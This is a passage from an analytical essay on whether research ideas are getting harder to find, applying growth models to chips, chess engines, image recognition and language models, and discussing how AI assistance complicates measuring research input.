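A fair comparison would use each older field's first decade, but the available records rarely cover it. The chip series begins in 1971, when microprocessors were new, but Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at the same rate throughout. Their estimate therefore can't show whether progress slowed early on.

In the cancer series, research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, both for breast cancer and for cancer as a whole, before it began to fall. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later. The early rise also helps explain why the half-life based on all cancer publications is as long as 116 years, since the average over the whole period includes both the rise and the fall.

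If θ, λ and β are constant and research input keeps growing, the law of motion cannot make research productivity rise and then fall. That pattern requires some other change, such as a new instrument or treatment that temporarily raises θ. But cancer research was already an old field in 1975, so the rise there is better evidence that research productivity can recover than that it normally rises in a field's first years.

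Research productivity for new drugs also recovered partway, according to the 2019 appendix. It fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but by 2014 the total decline since 1970 was only fivefold. A half-life calculated in 2007 would have been about 11 years, compared with the 20 years in the table. ImageNet's record covers only 2012 to 2017, so a similar reversal could change its half-life even more.

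### Returns to research in other software

Older software fields are a closer match for machine learning, especially where researchers measured input the same way, by counting authors. Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort, r, for three of them: the chess engine Stockfish; SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; and linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as scheduling deliveries.

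| Field | Years | r | Uncertainty in r | Growth in input for each doubling of the technology | Half-life of research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 (90% interval) | 1.2-fold | 8 years |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 (90% interval) | 1.9-fold | 10 years |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.3-fold | under 2 years |
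| American economy | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 16-fold | 13 years |

The input growth in the fifth column is 2 to the power 1/r. This figure and the half-lives assume steady growth, except for the Stockfish half-life, which is estimated from the fitted exponents. Bloom and colleagues' own data imply an r of about 0.32 for the American economy. Epoch AI describes the re-estimate of 0.25 as even more pessimistic.

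The estimate for computer vision, 1.44, falls between those for linear programming and SAT solvers. Yet research productivity halved every 13 months in vision, compared with every eight to ten years in the two older fields. The number of authors grew at 0.64 a year in vision and at 0.07 to 0.08 a year in the older fields. This is the clearest evidence that productivity in vision fell so steeply more because researchers entered the field quickly than because ideas were unusually scarce.

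The estimate for SAT solvers should be treated with caution, even though it is the only one in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time from a paper that found algorithms had contributed at least as much progress as hardware, assuming that hardware had doubled in speed every two years. The linear programming figure also comes from a single average, a ninefold gain in efficiency over 20 years.

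### Why the simple ratio failed for chess

Stockfish has much better data. Its developers measure each version's strength in Elo points, the standard rating scale for chess players, and they know how many points extra computing time is worth. Erdil and colleagues converted points into efficiency with the formula

gain in efficiency = exp(gain in Elo / 143)

An improvement of 99 points is therefore equivalent to doubling the computing time. Research input is the number of tests that the project's volunteer-run testing system completed each day. This measures experiments more than people, so the result is not directly comparable with results based on the number of authors.

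The simple ratio of growth rates gives an r of 2.4 for Stockfish, compared with 0.83 from the full fit. At the fitted value, the 23% yearly growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. Most of the observed 55% growth therefore came about because Stockfish started with many improvements within reach, like the fast-starting field in the earlier example.

The simple ratio wrongly credits all of that progress to the growth in testing. If the number of tests had stayed constant, efficiency would still have improved for years, and dividing its growth by the zero growth in tests would have given an infinite r. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio becomes accurate if input keeps rising and λ is large, but Stockfish's fitted λ of 0.39 was too small.

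The jump in 2020, when the developers introduced a neural network, is a less likely explanation. A fourfold jump would have added only about 0.13 to the average yearly growth rate over 11 years. Removing it would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 1.8, which is still more than double the fitted value. The ratio could be just as misleading for computer vision, or any other young field in which only the average growth rate is known.

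At the average growth rates, the fitted exponents imply that research productivity in Stockfish declined at about 0.40 a year, halving every 1.7 years. That is as steep as the decline in image recognition, even though chess programming is decades old. Productivity in a new project in an old field can apparently fall as fast as in a young field if the project begins with plenty of room for improvement.

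### A neural network arrives in an old field

Stockfish's switch to a neural network resembles AlexNet's arrival in computer vision. In both cases, a learned component replaced a hand-designed one and performance rose suddenly. The chess engine can therefore help test whether such a leap makes later improvements easier to find.

With Stockfish's fitted β of 0.48, a sudden doubling of efficiency that changed nothing else would reduce the growth rate by 28% until research input rose enough to make up the difference. If the network had also opened up many new ideas, for example by doubling θ, growth would have been about 44% higher than before efficiency doubled.

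Erdil and colleagues fitted one set of exponents to the whole period from 2013 to 2024, so their results do not show which of these happened. They did test the model's predictions by estimating it from the first 80% of the observations, which included the leap, and predicting the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under this model as under one in which testing had no effect.

So testing probably continued to matter after the switch, which modestly supports the law. This is not evidence against a reset, since both models assumed that θ and β stayed the same. The overall r of less than 1 is slightly more informative, because we might expect high returns over the whole period if the network had greatly refilled the supply of ideas. But an 11-year average could still hide four years of easy progress.

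The switch also shows that smooth growth curves predict new paradigms poorly. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model only to data from before the leap, it gave little indication that one was coming. Even after they included the leap, simulations seldom produced another as large. A 2011 forecast for image recognition would have had the same problem.

### What counts as one idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on how one defines an idea. Calculated from the same data on chips and researchers, research productivity between 1971 and 2014 fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

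Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes from one field to another. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips and crops by percentage growth but in medicine by years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by a fairly constant amount each year. Guzey and colleagues argue that if one chooses a unit in which past progress looks steady, research productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers grows.

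In response to the more general charge that they mismeasured output, Bloom and colleagues argue that research input in their cases doubles every 10 to 15 years, so the correct measure of output would also have to double that often for research productivity to stay constant. An error of about a percentage point in the growth rate would make little difference.

This argument is persuasive for the growth rate of the economy, which has clearly not doubled every 15 years. It does not resolve the objection about chips, because the number of transistors added each year did double about every two years. The definition of an idea has to depend on the question. Percentage growth is the right measure for finding out how many researchers it takes to keep Moore's law going.

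In machine learning, too, the trend in research productivity depends on whether progress is measured in proportional or absolute terms. If efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months for ten years, its growth rate was constant, but its level and the absolute gain per year both rose about 10,000-fold. The number of deep learning authors rose about 580-fold. Research productivity would therefore have fallen about 580-fold in proportional terms and risen about 18-fold in absolute terms.

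### Whether the right researchers are in the count

Guzey and colleagues also argue that the result for Moore's law is not robust to reasonable changes in the research input. The blog Nintil found that Intel dominates the spending data. Intel raised its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD raised its spending 2.4-fold. From 2016 onwards, AMD's processors improved sixfold on one speed test, while Intel's improved by a factor of 1.5. Intel may have become worse at research while ideas remained as easy to find.

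To check, Nintil left out Intel and AMD and counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or eightfold after adjusting for either wages or inflation, so research productivity still fell sharply.

Nintil considers its estimate of an eightfold fall over 20 years consistent with Bloom and colleagues' narrowest industry-wide estimate, which was also an eightfold fall, but over 43 years. If Moore's law held steady, Nintil's figures give a half-life of about 6.6 years, so the decline is steeper with the alternative input than in the original baseline. Intel therefore does not explain the whole result, although the exact rate remains uncertain.

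Erdil and colleagues raise a deeper problem: the statistical link between researchers and productivity growth is weak in the American data. When they refitted the model to 100 random resamples, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that additional researchers slow progress. They think readers who do not already believe that this measure of research drives productivity have little reason to trust the estimate of β.

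Weak evidence of an effect doesn't show that there is none, though, especially when productivity and research input are so closely correlated. Erdil and colleagues accept that the main finding should hold if λ is well above zero, and it would be strange if research made no difference to technology.

Unmeasured inputs are another concern. Bloom and colleagues reply that their measure of research productivity already includes the help a field gets from outside, so an omitted input creates a false decline only if it grew more slowly than the measured one. Computing power for experiments, the largest omitted input in machine learning, probably grew faster than the measured input, so leaving it out understates the decline.

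### Are patents getting harder to find?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure ideas directly instead of inferring them from economic growth. It links patents to confidential census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, then examines separately whether research still produced patents and whether patents were still associated with growth.

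They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending had risen. The same was true of frequently cited patents and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk, summarising an earlier version of the study, reports that firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

Additional research spending also seemed to become more effective. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research tended to obtain 0.26% more patents, and by the mid-2010s the figure was 0.48%. Fort and colleagues do not claim that the spending caused all of these patents, but the figure should have fallen if ideas were becoming scarcer.

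The disagreement with earlier work comes partly from which firms are in the sample. Among publicly traded companies, which Bloom and colleagues used for one of their tests, the raw number of patents per research dollar did fall, but those companies account for a shrinking share of American patents. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents also fell, from 73% to 12%, as technology and service firms became more important.

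The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker stayed fairly steady, while the growth that patents could not explain declined. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into economic growth. In particular, innovative firms no longer take customers from less productive ones as readily.

However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas firms do not patent could matter more for growth and could be getting harder to find. Also, if each patent adds a similar amount to the stock of ideas, patents per researcher measure absolute output, not proportional gains. As long as crowding is mild, patents per researcher rise whenever β is below 1, even as proportional gains get harder. A rise is therefore hard to reconcile with a β of 3 for the American economy, but consistent with the 0.3 to 0.7 estimated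 for computer vision.

A steady flow of patents could also hide a fall in what each one contributes, as the flow of papers did in metric learning. Fort and colleagues' breakthrough measure partly addresses this problem because it gives more weight to inventions that later work resembles.

Their explanation for slow economic growth, weak competition between firms, has little bearing on benchmark results. A better image classifier raises the record as soon as its inventors publish the score, whether or not anyone buys it, so weak competition cannot explain the slowdown on ImageNet.

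## Language models and whether the supply of ideas was refilled

Progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015, but the transformer appeared in 2017, and language models built on it soon drew much of the field's attention. If the easy ideas in deep learning were running out, the transformer may have supplied new ones, and reasoning training may have done so again in 2024. Language models have become more efficient at least as quickly as image classifiers did. But most of the efficiency gain that experiments can explain comes from two changes, and both would have helped much less if developers had not kept increasing their computing power.

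### How fast efficiency grew

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.04 a year, slightly faster than the halving every nine months estimated for image classification.

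They collected about 231 models tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, and fitted versions of the equation

loss = E + a / N^p + b / D^q

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Each year of better algorithms is modeled as multiplying N and D by constant factors. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two growth rates. If better algorithms double both the effective size of a network and the effective amount of text every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months.

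Like the equation fitted to image classifiers, this one assumes a constant rate of progress, so it can't show whether the transformer changed the pace. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents p and q could change, and these predicted unseen results almost as well. The choice matters because a better exponent helps large models more than small ones, whereas the main version assumes an improvement helps models of every size equally.

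A later study led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the results of many benchmarks on one capability scale and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, a growth rate of 1.79. This doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while benchmark scores also reflect what developers do to a model afterwards.

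### Two changes account for most of the explained gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas produced these savings. They varied the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

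Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, or mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each piece. Adding published estimates for these three raises the total to about 76-fold, still far short of the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that they take from the earlier estimate.

Much of the missing gain appears in larger models. In experiments with transformers and LSTMs of between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. By contrast, undoing four later refinements of the transformer hardly changed how quickly it improved with size, so those refinements save about the same share of compute in small and large models.

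The other change that depends on scale is in how a compute budget is divided between network size and training text. A 2020 rule, named after its lead author Jared Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into larger networks. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases the network and the training text in equal proportion. The table shows the gains that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

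| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the extrapolation is long. If it spans a factor of 100,000 in compute, an error of 0.05 in the exponent would change the transformer's advantage by a factor of 1.8. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since few people have studied how to scale it up, and Melis and colleagues had already shown how much an LSTM can gain from careful tuning. But when Gundlach's team varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the explained gain.

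Training data is a more serious gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and left it out of the 3,360-fold total. They cite one dataset whose creators claim a tenfold gain, although most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Data selection could therefore account for a good part of the remaining 6.5-fold difference, and it might include many small ideas that a study of network designs would not cover.

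On these figures, the transformer contributed mainly through its own efficiency gain, so it resembles a jump in the level of the technology more than a rise in θ, which would have made every later researcher more productive. The other gains multiply to about 9.6-fold. Even if all of them date from after 2017, they would have doubled efficiency only every 22 months up to 2023. The controlled re-tests, in which few changes to the transformer brought a lasting benefit, are consistent with this interpretation.

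### Why steady progress can hide a depleted stock

Unlike the gain from an ordinary leap, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing as models became larger. Gundlach and colleagues report that the compute budgets of notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at this rate while their design stays the same. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

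The first of these figures implies that the advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35, since 4.1 to that power is about 1.6. A researcher who tracks efficiency against a 2012 baseline would therefore see exponential progress even if nobody had new ideas. This effect may account for a good deal of the progress implied by the earlier doubling times for language models.

Growing compute could also make new ideas easier to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves almost nothing in a training run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Researchers working at the smaller scale would have had little reason to adopt it. When compute grows, it becomes an easy improvement, as do any other unused ideas that only help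 larger models.

In Jones's picture of a pond with 100 fish, this is like opening a new pond every year. The catch could stay the same for a decade even if people emptied each pond within months. To put the idea into the law of motion, let the ease of progress rise with training compute, C:

growth rate of A = θ · C^γ · A^(−β) · I^λ

In steady growth the right-hand side must stay constant, so β · g_A = λ · g_I + γ · g_C, where g_C is the growth rate of compute. Dividing by β · g_I gives

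g_A / g_I = λ/β + (γ/β) · (g_C / g_I)

The usual estimate of r, the returns to research effort, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input, but the true value is only λ/β. Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, with research input growing at 0.5 a year and compute at 1.41 a year (4.1-fold). Efficiency then grows at 0.67 a year, which gives an estimated r of 1.33, while the true value is 0.63. If compute stopped growing, efficiency growth would eventually slow to 0.31 a year, less than half its old rate.

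If increases in scale keep supplying new ideas, progress should stay steady for as long as compute budgets rise. The same would be true if the field still had plenty of easy ideas. The two explanations predict different outcomes once compute stops growing, which has not happened so far. Gundlach et al. found that most refinements work equally well at every scale, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the first explanation, that each new scale makes a new set of small improvements possible. Their results support the narrower claim that a few major changes became more valuable with scale.

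### Returns to research effort in language models

The simple ratio of growth rates gives a rough r for language models. The first two rows below use progress figures from Epoch AI, where Ho and several co-authors on the 2024 estimate worked. The input growth is only an illustrative assumption, in which the number of researchers doubles every year and compute for experiments grows 4.1-fold, as fast as training budgets.

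The last column combines people and compute using a formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), originally from a model by Ryan Greenblatt. Software progress in this formula is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so combined input grows at 0.55 × 0.69 + 0.45 × 1.41, or 1.02 a year.

| Measure of progress | Growth per year | r, counting people only | r, counting people and compute |
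|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 1.04 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Capability across many benchmarks (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.79 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Explained gains at 2023 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.74 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Gains at a budget of 10^16 operations (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The last row uses Gundlach's estimate that algorithms became only about 20 times as efficient at that small budget, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Across the table, r ranges from 0.3 to 2.6. Forethought's 2025 modelling of AI software in general allowed for values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2.

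The threshold would also change if AI systems did all the research with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, because only the labour part of the input could grow. With Greenblatt's exponents, progress would accelerate only if r in the last column were above 1/0.55, or 1.82. The highest value in that column, 1.76 before rounding, is slightly below this.

Researchers at Forethought and Epoch AI disagree about how far scale-dependence lowers these estimates. Davidson, who writes for Forethought, links to two Epoch AI essays as examples of the argument that scale-dependence makes self-accelerating progress less likely. He agrees that it does but thinks the effect is probably small, because AI companies compare new methods with their own recent ones, not with an LSTM from 2012.

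His example again uses invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. The company can remove the effect of scale by training a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the efficiency gain is 2.5-fold.

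This correction lowers progress, measured as a growth rate, from 1.20 to 0.92, or by 24%. That would reduce an r of 1.3 to about 1, so even a modest bias could change the answer. Davidson suspects that companies make such comparisons every few months. Compute grows less in that time, so the bias should be smaller.

A weakness of this correction is its assumption that researchers would have found the 2026 methods without the 2026 budget. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement which depends on scale may look unimpressive in small experiments, so limited compute could keep researchers from discovering it. Downscaled training runs can't test this assumption because they only measure the value of methods that have already been found.

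More historical data of the same kind won't resolve this, because researchers, compute and efficiency have all risen together. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued for experiments for this reason. A company could, for instance, give comparable teams different amounts of compute and measure how much each team's methods improve. Davidson describes a downscaled run that would be simpler, since it needs only the previous year's budget, and he asks companies to publish the results.

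### Reasoning training

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as using about ten times more pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost more to run. At one doubling every eight months, a tenfold gain equals about 27 months of ordinary progress.

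Capabilities also began to improve faster around that time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general capability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures and finds no acceleration in one of them, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the new ideas helped most with the kinds of tasks developers were training models to do.

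At OpenAI, this progress was largely separate from pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training.

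This is much like the new product lines that Bloom and colleagues describe. It is better evidence than the transformer that the supply of ideas was refilled, because the overall pace of improvement rose and stayed higher for two years. But developers also began to use more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering each question, so part of the faster pace must come from the added compute.

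### The 2026 loss record

Pretraining then sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity used to compare language models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, where 2.7 means that each piece of text was as hard to predict as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

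METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The slow early rate reflects a long stall more than slow, steady progress. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, about as much as the first fitted line falls in three and a half years. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either fitted line. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years averages 0.06 a year, less than half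 the recent rate.

In any case, the sevenfold figure does not show a sevenfold rise in the rate of discovery, because larger training runs also lower the loss. The compute needed for a given fall depends on the minimum loss any model could reach, which nobody knows. For illustration, suppose the loss above that minimum is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.093, the exponent from Gundlach's experiments. Falling from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would then take 7 times the compute if the minimum is zero and 134 times if it is 0.5.

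According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself acknowledges that the unknown floor is a problem. Mowshowitz adds that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text, which could distort the comparison, but he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

Other companies' figures are mixed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss record, which also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, warns that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*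 (2026). People had tended to assume the models took more, so better methods probably contributed more to them than people thought.

Google DeepMind, however, saw no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in recent gains, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The two statements are compatible if that help only offset ideas becoming harder to find.

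General measures of capability also don't show the sudden break seen in OpenAI's loss. An article on the Swedish site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes a METR note suggesting this may be because models differ in how well they use a long written answer. A model with a worse pretraining loss could make up for it by reasoning at greater length. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Until someone tests it, the loss record is good evidence of a burst in OpenAI's pretraining but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

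### When AI does part of the research

Every estimate of research productivity so far has divided progress by people, money or compute. Counting people understates research input when AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. If a company's progress doubles while its staff stays the same size, progress per researcher also doubles. That could mean easy ideas have become plentiful again, or that the company is using twice as much labour, half of it from machines.

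The error can also hide part of a decline. Suppose that progress is steady, the number of researchers grows at 0.3 a year, and AI increases the work each one does at 0.5 a year. By headcount, research productivity falls by 26% a year. But effective labour grows at 0.8 a year, so productivity per unit of effective labour falls by 55% a year, with a half-life of 10 months instead of 2.3 years.

It is hard to measure how much labour AI adds. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because people write more code when it takes less effort, and the additional code is worth less than the code they would have written anyway.

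METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He argues that if AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas, and that this compute accounts for part of the acceleration. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute raises it by 100%. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If a fifth of the new labour came from hiring people, AI's direct share would be 44%.

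The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, doubts that AI labour explains any of the acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, each company sped up once, for the same reason. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first speed-up, so on this view new ideas about training may have caused both.

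AI labour and easier-to-find ideas could each explain part of the recent acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Attributing more of the speed-up to AI labour leaves less evidence that ideas became easier to find.

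A usable measure of input would have to add up human work, AI work and compute for experiments, each weighted by its contribution. Even then, input would no longer be independent of output, because better models supply more research labour. A raises I as well as the other way round, so a regression of one on the other would confuse the two effects. This was less of a problem in the older data, because the number of researchers then depended on how many people chose to join the field.
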